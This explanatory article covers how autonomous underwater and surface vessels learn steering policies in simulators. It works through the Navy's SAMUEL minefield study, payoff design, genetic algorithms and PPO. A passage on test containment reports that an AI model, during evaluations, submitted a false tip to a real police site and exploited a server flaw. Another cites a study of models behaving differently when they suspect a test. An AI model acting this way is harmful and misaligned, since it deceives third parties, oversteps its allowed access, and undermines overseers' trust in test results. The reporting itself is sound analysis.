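# Learning and testing an autonomous vessel's rules in a simulator, and what the results prove about hostile waters

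## Why let a vehicle make its mistakes in a simulator

An autonomous vessel is a boat or submersible that sets its own course and speed from its sensor readings, without a crew or remote pilot. Engineers can write the rules for those choices by hand or have a program learn them by trial and error. Because an error at sea can lose a vessel, developers usually run the trials in a simulator and use only the finished rules at sea.

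A US Navy project of the early 1990s shows the method on a small scale. Alan Schultz and John Grefenstette, of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, wanted an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) to cross a dense minefield and meet a stationary object on the other side. The vehicle had only approximate readings of its own position and the object's. Its sonar covered 70 degrees in seven equal cells, and it occasionally missed a mine or showed one that was not there. At every step the vehicle had to set a turn and a speed, and it was lost if it struck a mine or ran out of fuel. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (1992) describes how they used a learning program named SAMUEL to find the steering rules through trials with a simulated vehicle in simulated minefields.

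### The basic terms

A *rule* maps a range of sensor readings to an action. Under one rule in the minefield work, roughly stated, the vehicle goes straight ahead if the goal lies between 11 and 1 o'clock and the middle sonar cell shows nothing closer than 180 units. All the rules that together steer the vehicle make up its *rule set*. A *policy* is any mapping from what the vehicle senses to what it does, such as a rule set or a neural network.

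An *episode* is one mission from start to success or failure. Each minefield episode began with the vehicle in front of a newly generated random field and ended when the vehicle came within 50 units of the goal or the simulator counted it as lost. The *payoff* is the episode's score, which the learner tries to raise. A success scored 1. A failure scored 50 / (50 + range), where range is the vehicle's remaining distance from the goal. A vehicle lost 150 units short therefore scored 0.25, and one lost 950 units short scored 0.05. Failures scored higher the closer the vehicle got, but always less than half as much as a success. The learner received the payoff only at the end of the episode, and the payoff did not identify which of the many turns was the mistake.

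The *simulator* is the program that computes what the vehicle senses and what its actions lead to. The *target environment* is the place where the vehicle will use the learned behaviour, in this case the sea. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, observed that research on similar learning systems usually did not distinguish the two. A researcher who trains and tests in the same simulated world cannot find out what happens when the real world differs from it.

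### The argument for the simulator

The reason that Grefenstette and his co-authors gave in 1990 was that "making mistakes on real systems may be costly or dangerous". Two years later Schultz and Grefenstette repeated it and added a point about time. A real vehicle may allow only a limited number of experiences, while a simulator can often run faster than real time. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

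1. A learner has to try behaviour that may fail.
2. Failures at sea are costly, dangerous and slow to collect.
3. Failures in a simulator cost only computing time, and their effects stay inside it.
4. What works in the simulator works well enough at sea.

Whether a program has to learn from its own mistakes depends on how much people already know about the task. Grefenstette and colleagues describe three alternatives. A program can generalise from examples if it has a large stock of them. If it has a thorough theory of the task and an expert to observe, it can work out why the expert's moves succeed. If engineers have a tractable mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings, they can use well-developed methods from control theory. But for many tasks in which each decision affects the next, nobody has a database of examples or a complete theory that a computer could use.

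The minefield looks like such a task. Seven sonar cells with 20 possible distances each can produce more than a billion combined readings, so a log of past missions would cover only a small fraction of them. Recordings of a skilled human pilot would help more, but they would mostly show the situations that a skilled pilot gets into, so a learner that strays into trouble would find little in them to copy.

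The alternative was to write the rules by hand. Schultz and Grefenstette wrote some, but these rules brought the vehicle through the field in only 8 of 100 episodes. SAMUEL still needed them as a starting point, because random behaviour never got through and would have given it no successes to build on. Improving on them still took trial and error.

A developer might instead have experts grade every move as the vehicle makes it, so that the learner need not wait for a wreck to discover a mistake. Grefenstette and colleagues expected that, for complex tactical problems, creating a reliable critic of single moves would take about as much work as writing the best rules by hand. That premise seems fair for tasks of this kind, but it does not apply to every task. For example, a vessel that only has to hold a straight course in open water can use a conventional autopilot, which developers can build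 without having to learn from wrecks.

In the minefield task, SAMUEL scored each candidate rule set over 20 episodes. The starting rules succeeded 8 percent of the time, so scoring them once with real vehicles would lose 18 of the 20 on average. Learning then ran for 100 rounds of revision. Testing just one candidate per round would take 2,000 episodes, and SAMUEL worked with a whole population of candidates. Assuming, for illustration, that each mission lasts an hour, 2,000 missions would keep one vehicle busy for 83 days without a pause, even if it survived them all.

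Some failures cost less. In *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993), Schultz and Grefenstette moved on to wheeled laboratory robots with rings of touch sensors around the base. A robot that bumped into something had failed the task, but presumably it could try again a minute later. They still did the learning in a simulator, citing operating costs and time as well as the possible loss of the vehicle. At sea, the consequences of a failure vary a great deal. An AUV that runs out of fuel in a sheltered bay needs a tow, and a developer could reasonably let it practise some things in the water. A surface vessel that experiments with giving way in a shipping lane puts other people at risk, which is a reason to use a simulator whatever the vessel's price.

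### Whether the failures stay inside

The minefield simulator was a closed program, so a simulated vehicle that hit a simulated mine harmed nobody. But a test is contained only if people set it up that way. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model used a form on a real Philadelphia police site to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and similar cases into four kinds, including the use of a software flaw to run commands on a server, and rates their real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company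 has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A learner's mistakes in a simulator can still do harm if the test setup includes something real. The laboratory robots of 1993 came with a simulator that could stand in for the robot without any change to the user's program. This was convenient, but it also meant that the same program would move a real machine if it was connected to the robot instead. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, where the vehicle's real computers or parts run against simulated surroundings, a live thruster or radio link would let the learner's mistakes affect the real world. The mistakes are harmless if engineers have disconnected whatever could do harm and checked that it is disconnected.

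Failures in a simulator do almost no harm, but the premise leaves out the work of building one. A more faithful simulator takes more work and may run more slowly. For the minefield, the builders settled for a simple two-dimensional world with noisy sensors.

### The premise that carries the weight

The remaining claim is that what works in the simulator works well enough at sea, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If trial and error turned out to be unnecessary, or failures at sea did little harm, the simulator would only have been a waste of effort. But if the learned behaviour does not carry over, a developer sends a vehicle into a minefield because its rules scored excellently in the simulator. The developer also can't settle this claim by reasoning alone, as they can with containment. Finding out how well the rules work at sea requires trials there, which the simulator was supposed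 to avoid.

In 1993 the Navy researchers Schultz and Grefenstette listed this as an "important assumption" of their work, and they asserted it only for "many interesting tasks". The group's evidence by then came from training rules in one simulator and testing them in another that differed by known amounts in its noise and in how much the starting conditions varied. They concluded that learned rules carry over as long as the training simulator is noisier and more varied than the target.

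This is useful evidence about one sort of difference, but weaker evidence about the sea, because both worlds were programs and the researchers chose the differences between them. A real environment also differs in ways that nobody has thought to vary. Schultz and Grefenstette reported that their simulator for the laboratory robots handled badly or lacked communication and processing delays, certain types of noise, and the non-linear behaviour of the real sensors. Their 1993 paper describes how the robots would run rules learned in simulation but gives no success rates for the physical machines.

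They considered the natural remedy, a better simulator, but argued that improving it means writing in more human knowledge of the domain, until the builders have in effect put the desired behaviour there themselves. Learning was meant to avoid that labour, so they preferred to put less work into the simulator and more into a learner that could tolerate its errors. The preference makes sense for a laboratory with few staff and slow computers. How much error a learner can tolerate has to be tested by experiment, and the difference between performance in the simulator and in the target environment is now called the sim-to-real gap.

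A vehicle can also do worse in the simulator than at sea. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six AI models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six had lower success rates in the tests. Language models are very different from vessels in a minefield, and the likely cause in that study, the models' guesses about what a test was for, does not apply to steering rules. But a simulator can still be harder than the sea if its builders make it so. Adding extra noise, as the Navy group advises, is meant to make the rules sturdier, but it also makes the score a less reliable forecast of performance at sea.

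### Training, searching and estimating

How good a simulator has to be, and in what respects, depends on whether the developer is using it to train a policy, to look for the policy's failures, or to estimate how often the policy will fail. These uses are easy to confuse because the same program can serve for all three.

For training, the simulator mainly has to rank behaviours correctly. If a change to the rules raises the payoff both in the simulator and at sea, learning goes in the right direction, even if every simulated success rate is wrong. When engineers use the simulator to look for failures, the failures it produces must be ones that could happen at sea. An impossible failure wastes an engineer's afternoon. A failure that the simulator cannot produce is a worse problem, because no amount of searching will find it. Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use, because the figures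 themselves have to be right. The simulator must get the outcome right in each situation, and situations must arise in it about as often as they do at sea.

The 1992 minefield study contains all three. SAMUEL trained for 100 rounds in fields of 25 mines. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested one rule set on 100 randomly chosen episodes to estimate its success rate, which finally reached 96 percent. They also switched learning off and ran a coarse search for weak spots, testing the experiment's best rules in three altered settings they had picked by hand, including fields with twice as many mines and fields where the mines drifted.

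A training score is a bad estimate of performance because the learner keeps the candidates that did well over their 20 episodes, and some of those were lucky in the fields they drew. Testing on fresh episodes removes the effect of that luck but not the simulator's errors. The success rate in the doubled minefields doesn't predict success at sea either, because the researchers chose those fields for their difficulty, not to match any known frequency at sea.

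People can also make the opposite mistake and read a high success rate as proof that the rules have no serious weakness. If a certain arrangement of mines defeats the rules every time but appears in only one random field out of a thousand, a test of 100 episodes will miss it about nine times in ten. Whether that matters depends on whether the arrangement is just as rare in the waters where the vehicle will go.

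### Two senses of hostile waters

How rare such an arrangement is depends partly on what makes the waters hostile. Hostile waters can mean harsh conditions, such as strong currents, poor sonar returns or drifting mines, which threaten the vehicle but do not react to it. In the minefield study, the mines drifted in random walks at seven units of speed whatever the vehicle did, and the vehicle's top speed was 40. A developer can in principle measure conditions like these, then have the simulator draw from the measured range and somewhat beyond it.

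Hostile can also mean that somebody in those waters wants the vehicle to fail. The Navy group had similar tasks in the air. In one, a missile steered toward a plane's predicted position. In another, the learner fought an enemy plane that had a weapon and the same sensors and actions as its own, and SAMUEL raised the success rate from about 40 percent to about 83. That enemy responded to what the learner did, but it followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the 83 percent is a result against only one way of fighting. An opponent who watches the vehicle and adapts can find the situation that used to arise once in a thousand missions and create it on every mission.

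A minefield is both a hazard and the work of an opponent, who lays mines where vessels are likely to pass. The simulator scattered its mines at random, so it left out the opponent's choices. A minelayer who knew that the vehicle's sonar covered 70 degrees in coarse ten-degree cells would have good reason to place mines to exploit those limits, and the 96 percent result does not measure how well the rules would work in that minefield.

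## How a system writes, tries and revises its own rules

The rule set that crossed 96 percent of the random minefields started as five rules that Schultz and Grefenstette wrote by hand. SAMUEL (Strategy Acquisition Method Using Empirical Learning) improved on them by repeatedly steering simulated vehicles with many different rule sets, scoring the missions, and building new rule sets from the ones that scored well. Most of the method comes from the group's 1990 work on a simulated plane that had to dodge a missile. The minefield version added several ways to rewrite individual rules.

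### From sensor readings to a move

At every time step the simulator supplies twelve readings. Seven are the distances reported by the sonar cells, up to 200 units, with a special value for an empty cell. The other five are the range to the goal, its bearing (as a clock position, with 12 o'clock dead ahead), the vehicle's speed, the vehicle's latest turn and the time elapsed. SAMUEL then sets a turn of up to 30 degrees either way and a speed between 0 and 40, both in steps of five, which makes 117 possible moves.

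A rule's conditions give a lower and an upper limit for some of the readings, and its actions give a turn, a speed or both. A reading that the rule does not mention can have any value. Put into words, the five starting rules were:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| the goal is between 11 and 1 o'clock and the middle sonar cell shows nothing closer than 180 units | go straight |
| the goal is between 11 and 1 o'clock and the middle cell shows an object at 10 to 190 units | turn 30 degrees left |
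| the goal is between 2 and 6 o'clock | turn 30 degrees right |
| the goal is between 6 and 10 o'clock | turn 30 degrees left |
| (no condition) | choose any speed |

These rules got only 8 vehicles in 100 through because they have obvious flaws. They use only one of the seven sonar cells, so a mine slightly off the bow has no effect on the steering. They always dodge left. When they turn toward the goal, they ignore the sonar altogether, and the speed is random throughout.

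To choose a move, SAMUEL counts how many of each rule's conditions the current situation meets and keeps the rules with the highest count. Suppose the goal is dead ahead and the middle cell shows an object at 120 units. The situation meets both conditions of the "turn left" rule for objects ahead, but only the bearing condition of the "go straight" rule, so the vehicle turns left. If no rule matches completely, SAMUEL uses the closest match, so the vehicle always has a move, though it may be one meant for a different situation.

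Often several rules tie and propose different moves. With the goal at exactly 6 o'clock, for example, one starting rule proposes a hard right turn and another a hard left. To settle such conflicts, SAMUEL gives each rule a *strength*, which is a running prediction of the payoff. Each proposed action gets a bid equal to the strength of the strongest rule behind it, and SAMUEL picks an action at random with probability proportional to its bid. If one rule of strength 0.9 proposes a left turn and three rules of strength 0.3 propose going straight, the bids are 0.9 and 0.3, so SAMUEL turns left three times out of four. Adding up the strengths instead would make the two actions equally likely. Grefenstette and colleagues wanted to prevent an action that usually ends badly from being chosen just because many weak rules propose it.

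SAMUEL runs this contest separately for the turn and for the speed, so the two can come from different rules. A sharp turn that worked at low speed may be combined with full speed. SAMUEL doesn't check whether the combination makes sense when it chooses a move, so only the outcome of the episode can penalise it.

### Dividing the credit among the rules

When an episode ends, SAMUEL has a single payoff and a long list of moves that led to it. Every rule that supported a move the vehicle actually made counts as active, and SAMUEL adjusts the strength of all active rules by the same formula. It takes away a small fraction of the rule's current value and adds the same fraction of the payoff:

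new estimate = (1 − c) × old estimate + c × payoff

In the 1990 experiments, the fraction c was 0.01. The payoff in the missile task was 1,000 if the plane escaped and otherwise 10 for every second it survived. If a rule's estimate is 750, an escape raises it to 0.99 × 750 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 752.5. If the missile instead hits the plane after ten seconds, the payoff is 100 and the estimate falls to 743.5. An estimate that already equals the payoff does not change.

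Each episode changes a rule's estimated value only slightly, which is useful because the formula doesn't separate a rule's own effect from the effects of other rules. A rule that makes a sensible turn early in the mission loses value if another rule later steers the vehicle into a mine. Over many episodes, a good rule should appear in more successes than failures, and its estimate slowly reflects this. By the formula, if a rule is active in all 20 episodes of an evaluation, its estimate moves only about 18 percent of the way from its old value to the average payoff of those episodes.

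The bids also account for how much the payoff varies. For each rule, SAMUEL keeps a running estimate of the variance, which is the squared difference between the actual and predicted payoffs. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz defined strength as the estimated mean minus the standard deviation, the square root of that variance. If the rule with a mean of 750 has a standard deviation of 200, its strength is 550. An escape raises it to about 552, and a hit after ten seconds lowers it to about 534, because the lower-than-predicted payoff reduces the mean and increases the standard deviation.

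The aim was to favour actions with predictable payoffs, which seems sensible in most cases, but it can favour the worse rule. Suppose that one rule in the minefield is active in episodes that succeed three times out of four and otherwise end 450 units short of the goal. The payoffs average 0.775, but they vary so much that the rule's strength is only about 0.39. Another rule is active only in episodes that end in a loss 60 units short. It earns 0.45 every time, so its strength is 0.45 and it outbids the rule that usually succeeds. The case is contrived, and the search among whole rule sets would counteract the error, because it compares average payoffs and ignores their spread.

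### Selecting and recombining whole rule sets

Changing strengths only changes which existing rules prevail. To find new rules, SAMUEL uses a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection. The program keeps a population of complete rule sets. In each round, or *generation*, it tries every rule set on 20 random episodes, and the rule set's average payoff determines how many copies of it go on to the next generation.

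Copying rule sets in proportion to payoff would stop working as the population improved, because a rule set averaging 0.95 would get hardly more copies than one averaging 0.90. SAMUEL therefore measures each average from a baseline and makes no copies of rule sets that fall below it. The baseline slowly follows the population's mean minus one standard deviation. If the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the baseline settles at 0.85. A rule set averaging 0.95 is then 0.10 above the baseline and one averaging 0.90 is 0.05 above it, so the better one gets twice as many copies on average.

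Copying alone would add nothing new, so SAMUEL also uses *crossover*, which divides the rules from a pair of selected rule sets between two offspring. Each rule stays intact, and the program tries to keep together rules that followed one another on the way to a success in the latest episodes. A rule that steers the vehicle around a mine may be of little use without the one that brings it back on course. Grefenstette and colleagues switched off crossover in the missile task to test its contribution, and the rule sets did significantly worse throughout the run.

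They also tried different ways to divide 2,000 episodes per generation among rule sets. Twenty rule sets with 100 episodes each improved quickly and then levelled off, because so small a population soon lost its variety. Five hundred rule sets with four episodes each started slowly and caught up later. A hundred rule sets with 20 episodes each learned fast and kept improving, so they settled on 20 episodes. Twenty episodes is a rough test of any one rule set, but a useful group of rules appears in many rule sets at once, so it is tested in far more than 20 episodes across the population.

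One reason to score whole rule sets, even when each rule already has a strength, is that poor sensors make different situations look alike. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, built a small puzzle in which two places give the same sensor reading, but a move that earns a high reward in one loses in the other. A standard method that learns a value for each combination of reading and action averaged the two places and settled on a policy worth 1.0 per attempt. A genetic algorithm that scored whole policies found one worth 1.875, which avoided the bad place altogether. A vehicle with a 70-degree sonar faces a similar problem. Two minefields can look the same from the bow but differ greatly on either side, and a rule set that avoids such places will score well even though no single rule can tell them apart.

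### Rewriting single rules

Crossover reshuffles existing rules. Six other operations change the rules inside one rule set, and five of them keep the original rule and add an altered copy that competes with it. A bad change therefore does little damage, so SAMUEL can try many changes.

- MUTATION makes a random change. It might widen a sonar condition from 150–200 units to 10–200.
- CREEP makes the smallest possible change, for example from 150–200 to 140–200.
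- SPECIALIZE narrows a general rule that was active in a successful episode.
- GENERALIZE widens a rule that steered the vehicle in a successful episode although it fitted the readings only partly, so that next time it will fit them fully.
- MERGE takes two strong rules with the same action and writes one rule that covers every situation either of them covered.
- DELETE removes a rule that is weak, has not been active recently, or lies wholly within a stronger rule.

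Schultz and Grefenstette illustrate SPECIALIZE with a rule that has no conditions and allows any turn and any speed. In a successful episode, this rule was active at time 4, with the goal at a range of 500 units and a bearing of 6 o'clock, and the vehicle happened to turn by −15 degrees at speed 10. SPECIALIZE then creates a new rule to turn by −15 degrees at speed 10 when the time is between 2 and 11, the range is between 300 and 1,000, and the bearing is between 3 and 9 o'clock. Each limit lies about halfway between the reading and the end of the sensor's scale, so each condition covers about half the scale. The range scale runs from 0 to 1,500, so the upper limit on range is 1,000, halfway between 500 and 1,500.

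The new rule starts with a high strength, on the grounds that its action succeeded at least once in a similar situation. The vehicle did reach the goal after making this turn, but the turn may have been a mistake that later moves corrected. SAMUEL does not check whether it was. It adds the rule and uses later payoffs to evaluate it.

SPECIALIZE and GENERALIZE both depend on successful episodes, so SAMUEL needed the hand-written rules in the minefield. In the missile task it could start from random behaviour, which sometimes succeeded, and even an 8 percent success rate was enough to start both operations.

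DELETE can remove rules that protect against rare dangers, because inactivity is one of its grounds for removal. A rule that saves the vehicle from an unusual arrangement of mines will be inactive most of the time. Moriarty and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. When a situation rarely comes up, random changes to the rule for it don't lower the score, so the changes accumulate and the population can lose a correct answer it once had. They point out that neural networks can forget in a similar way, because the many updates from common situations outweigh the few from rare ones.

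### Results in the minefield

Schultz and Grefenstette ran the 100 generations of training ten times and averaged the results. The table compares the learned rules with the starting rules in the training conditions and the three altered settings.

| Test field | Success with the starting rules | Success with the learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mines | 8% | 96% |
| 50 mines | 1% | 46% |
| 25 drifting mines | 1% | 91% |
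| 50 drifting mines | 0% | 41% |

The learned rules scored five percentage points lower when the mines drifted, at either density. The researchers were not surprised by so small a drop, since the rules choose each move from the latest readings without planning a path. A planner that mapped a complete route in advance would have had to replace it repeatedly as the mines moved.

Doubling the mines from 25 to 50 did far more harm, cutting the survival rate from 96 percent to 46. If every mine were an independent danger, the rate would have fallen only to about 92 percent (0.96 × 0.96), so the trouble presumably comes from mines in combination. Schultz and Grefenstette put part of it down to the coarse and noisy sonar. At its full reach of 200 units, a ten-degree cell is about 35 units wide, so two mines with a gap between them can look like a wall, and a narrow gap can look wider than it is.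 This had rarely come up during training. The group's 1990 experiments examined how training conditions affect performance under other conditions.

The improvement over the starting rules is large, but those rules were weak. They used only one of the seven sonar cells, and an engineer could surely have done better than 8 percent with another week of work. Later work with SAMUEL started from better rules. Moriarty and colleagues describe a task in which a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The human-written rules succeeded 70 percent of the time, and fifty generations of learning in a simulator raised this to 93.5 percent.

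The number of simulated vehicles lost in learning the minefield rules has to be estimated, because the 1992 paper gives no population size. The 1990 experiments normally used 100 rule sets of at most 32 rules each. If the minefield work did the same, one run took 100 rule sets × 20 episodes × 100 generations, or 200,000 missions. The share of vehicles lost fell from 92 percent at the start to about 4 percent at the end. If it fell at a constant rate, the run lost 96,000 vehicles. A summary table in the paper lists the 96 percent survival rate under generation 50, and if learning was essentially complete by then, the loss is closer to 52,000. Both estimates are probably a little low, because the population always included newly altered rule sets that did worse than the one chosen for testing.

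So a single run probably lost between 50,000 and 100,000 vehicles, and the ten runs together lost between half a million and a million. With a population of 50, these numbers would halve.

### What the payoff counts

The system revises its rules solely to raise the payoff, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 50 / (50 + range) for any other outcome. The partial credit guides the search early in training, when successes are rare, but the formula also determines what the rules will be good at.

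A vehicle that hits a mine 300 units from the goal scores 50 / 350, or about 0.14, and so does one that runs out of fuel at the same distance. The Navy could see these losses very differently, because the mine destroys the vehicle and the explosion may have revealed its presence, while a vehicle without fuel is intact and might be recovered or captured. SAMUEL had no information about this difference, so it had no basis for favoring one outcome over the other. The published success rates don't separate the two kinds of loss either, so a reader can't tell how many of the 4 failures in 100 were collisions.

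The simulator also gives the vehicle no safe way to abandon a mission. A human pilot who finds the way blocked can turn around and save the vehicle. In the minefield task, every episode that does not reach the goal counts as a loss, so a vehicle that turns back only runs out of fuel further away and scores lower. A vehicle 300 units from the goal, with a dense row of mines in front of it, scores 0.14 if it waits until its fuel runs out. A vehicle that charges ahead scores 1 if it gets through and at least 0.14 if it doesn't, so charging is better however small the chance of getting through. If the owners valued a completed mission at 1, a recovered vehicle at 0.6 and a lost one at 0, the vehicle should go on only if its chance of getting through were above 60 percent. The system could learn such caution only if the simulator allowed retreat and the payoff rewarded it.

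Partial credit can favour the rule set that succeeds less often. Suppose rule set A reaches the goal in 40 percent of episodes and fails early in the rest, 950 units out. Its average payoff is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. Rule set B reaches the goal in only 30 percent of episodes but gets to within 150 units in the rest. Its average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, so SAMUEL would make more copies of B. This matters little near the end of training, when the success rate is 96 percent and failures hardly affect the average. In the early generations, partial credit could steer the search toward rules that get close and then fail.

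The score omits many other things an operator might care about. Passing a mine with one unit to spare scores the same as giving it a wide berth, and arriving with the last drop of fuel scores the same as arriving with half a tank. Sensor noise somewhat discourages passing very close to mines, because noisy readings will sometimes cause a rule set that relies on tiny margins to lose. But SAMUEL can only improve what the payoff measures, so more episodes or a more faithful simulator would not teach the vehicle to keep fuel in reserve or avoid being heard.

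The same choice appears in recent work. In *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025) trained a controller for the BlueROV2, a small underwater robot, to cross a rectangular area with ten fixed obstacles. The task resembles the minefield crossing. Mari works for the French defence procurement agency. In their simulator, the controller receives rewards for forward progress, for getting a quarter, half and three quarters of the way, and for arriving. Colliding and leaving the permitted area both end the episode with the same penalty.

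Mari and colleagues report that in a test of 100 episodes, the robot arrived in 55, collided in 17 and left the area in 28. Most of the failures were departures, which in many waters would be less serious than collisions. But the robot did not learn to prefer departures, because the penalty did not favour them. Under the paper's formula for progress as written, each step that makes any headway earns a reward in proportion to the total progress so far. A winding route with many small advances could therefore earn more than a direct one, unless the weighting for direction and distance compensates.

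### Neural networks in place of rules

The policy of Mari and colleagues' robot is a neural network, not a set of rules like those SAMUEL wrote. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called *weights*. This one takes in 84 numbers, which give the distance and direction of the goal, a grid that marks where obstacles block the way, and the distance to the edge of the area in several directions. The inputs pass through three layers of 128 units each. The network then gives a probability for each of seven changes of heading, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. Counting the connections gives about 45,000 weights for the steering alone.

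Training such a network is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which means learning from payoffs by trial and error. SAMUEL is another form of it. The usual approach today is a *policy gradient*. The robot runs some episodes, picking its moves at random according to the network's probabilities. The training program then compares the result after each move with the result expected from that situation. If the result was better, the program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the move more probable in that situation, and if it was worse, to make the move less probable. The gradient specifies whether to raise or lower each of the 45,000 weights, and by how much relative to the others. SAMUEL had no equivalent of the gradient, so it changed a rule, tried the change, and kept it if the score did not fall.

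The program also trains a second set of weights, the *critic*, to predict the total future reward from each situation. The *advantage* of a move is the actual total minus the prediction. If the critic predicted 10 and the robot went on to collect 13, the advantage is 3. Like the strength of a rule in SAMUEL, the critic's output predicts a payoff and improves by comparison with what happened. But the critic makes a separate prediction for each situation, whereas a rule has one strength for all the situations it matches.

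Mari and colleagues multiply each reward by 0.95 for every step of delay, so a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36 percent of its value. Without the rewards for progress along the way, the early moves of a long crossing would get very little credit for the arrival.

An update that is too large can ruin a policy. The program collected its data with the old policy, and once the new one behaves very differently, those data no longer show how well it does. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that Mari and colleagues use, limits the damage. For each move in the data, it computes the ratio r between the move's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones. With A for the advantage, the program then tries to raise the average of

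min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the two limits counts as if it were exactly at the limit. Mari and colleagues set ε to 0.3. Suppose the old policy turned 15 degrees left in some situation with a probability of 0.20, and the turn worked out well. The program gains by making the turn more probable, but only up to 0.26, which is 1.3 times the old value. Beyond that the formula gives no further credit. If the turn worked out badly, the credit for making it less probable stops at 0.14. The cap applies only to changes in the right direction. If an update makes a bad move more probable, the loss counts in full, so the next adjustment pulls it back.

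The limit is soft, so a probability of 0.27 is still possible. A change made for one situation also alters the weights that govern all the others. Still, the limit lets the program use the same data several times before discarding them. Mari and colleagues go over each batch of 1,950 steps 30 times.

PPO also suits modern parallel hardware. *Learning to Dock* (2025) describes an AUV that learned to enter a docking station while thousands of simulated copies ran in parallel. Each update averages over a very large batch of fresh experience, which makes the direction of the adjustment more reliable. SAMUEL also benefited from parallel computers. In 1990 the Naval Research Laboratory ran it on a machine with 128 processors, each of which could test a different rule set.

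Other developers use methods that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. In *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), an AUV learned to reach random positions in open water within about 150,000 steps, or four hours of simulated time, on a computer with one consumer-grade graphics card. The training combined soft actor-critic with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal, so that each failure becomes an example of success. This addresses the problem that forced Schultz and Grefenstette to write starting rules, but it only works where one destination is much like another, because an attempt that ends at a mine doesn't show how to get anywhere useful.

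Developers monitor training through a few curves. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026), which applies PPO to an uncrewed aircraft, plots the critic's error, the size and direction of the policy updates, the randomness of the moves, and a weighted sum of these. It places the best point at step 55,296 of 100,000, where the critic's error and the sum are close to their lowest. The curves show whether training is stabilizing, but the developer has to count collisions in separate tests to find out how often the aircraft hits something.

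### What an engineer can no longer read

The Navy group chose readable rules. Many genetic learning systems of the time used strings of zeros and ones, which suit a genetic algorithm but are hard for people to understand. Grefenstette (1989), in *Incremental Learning of Control Strategies with Genetic Algorithms*, explains that symbolic rules would make it easier to add more traditional learning methods. He and his colleagues later added that readable rules let people write what they already knew into the system, as they did with the five starting rules, and explain what it had learned to human operators. In the missile work, they translated one learned rule, as it applied at one moment, into an instruction to turn softly toward a missile coming from behind at medium speed.

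In a neural network, as Moriarty and colleagues put it, the mapping from readings to actions is "stored implicitly in the weights". No single weight stands for "dodge left". A person who read all 45,000 weights would not discover that the policy ignores mines off the bow, but could see the same weakness within a minute by reading the starting rules for the minefield.

Failures are harder to diagnose in a neural network than in a planner with a readable formula. Mari and colleagues' network succeeded in about 74 percent of episodes on average during training, but in only 55 of the 100 test episodes. They suggest that the test layouts were harder, that the final policy behaves differently once learning stops, and that 100 episodes is a small sample. The small sample cannot explain much, since a policy with a true success rate of 70 percent would do this badly in only about one in a thousand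 such tests. They would have to run more episodes to decide between the other two explanations, because the network's weights can't be read as rules. The standard hand-designed planner they used for comparison reached the goal in just 8 of the same 100 layouts and collided in 76. An engineer can read this planner's formula, which should reject any move predicted to end in an obstacle. The 76 collisions therefore suggest that the planner was poorly set up, so the comparison may make the network look better than it is.

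SAMUEL's rules were readable only to a degree. If the 1990 limit applied, a rule set could contain 32 rules, with overlapping conditions, partial matches and a random draw between the bids. Grefenstette and colleagues noted that whether a rule has any effect depends on all the others. The 1992 paper prints the five starting rules but none of the learned ones, so its readers cannot check how the 96 percent rule set responds to a mine off the bow. Someone at the laboratory could have checked this, and could also have written a program to list the combinations of readings that no rule fully covers.

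Networks have largely replaced rules because conditions with an upper and a lower limit are manageable for twelve readings but impractical for a camera image or a raw sonar picture. The 2026 work on end-to-end planning feeds both into its networks. Networks are harder to maintain, however. After a collision, an engineer with SAMUEL's records can list the rules that were active in the last few steps and rewrite one of them, and the change will mostly affect situations that the rule applies to. With a network, the engineer can replay the same moment and get the same seven probabilities, but changing them requires further training. That training shifts weights that also steer the vehicle in every other situation, so the engineer has to repeat all the tests that the network had already passed.

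## What a maritime simulator computes, and how it is checked against the sea

Both rule sets and neural networks learn only from the numbers a simulator returns. A maritime simulator produces these numbers in a loop. It takes the policy's latest command, calculates the forces on the vessel, moves the vessel and everything around it forward by a fraction of a second, and computes what the sensors would now show. The policy then issues its next command. Each step has its own typical errors.

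### The vessel's motion

Simulators of surface vessels often treat the hull as a flat shape that slides and turns on the water. It has three speeds: forward (*surge*, u), sideways (*sway*, v) and the rate at which its heading changes (*yaw rate*, r). The MMG model, named after the Maneuvering Modeling Group, computes how these speeds change. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, used it to train a steering policy for a 17-ton unmanned vessel. Its equations are:

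m × (u′ − v × r) = X(hull) + X(propeller) + X(rudder)

m × (v′ + u × r) = Y(hull) + Y(propeller) + Y(rudder)

I × r′ = N(hull) + N(propeller) + N(rudder)

The equations apply Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. A prime marks a rate of change, m is the vessel's mass, and I is its moment of inertia, or how strongly it resists turning. X is the force along the hull, Y the force across it, and N the twisting moment. The terms v × r and u × r appear because the forward and sideways directions turn with the vessel. The program calculates accelerations from the rudder angle, propeller speed and present motion, then adds them up over small time steps to get the new speed, position and heading.

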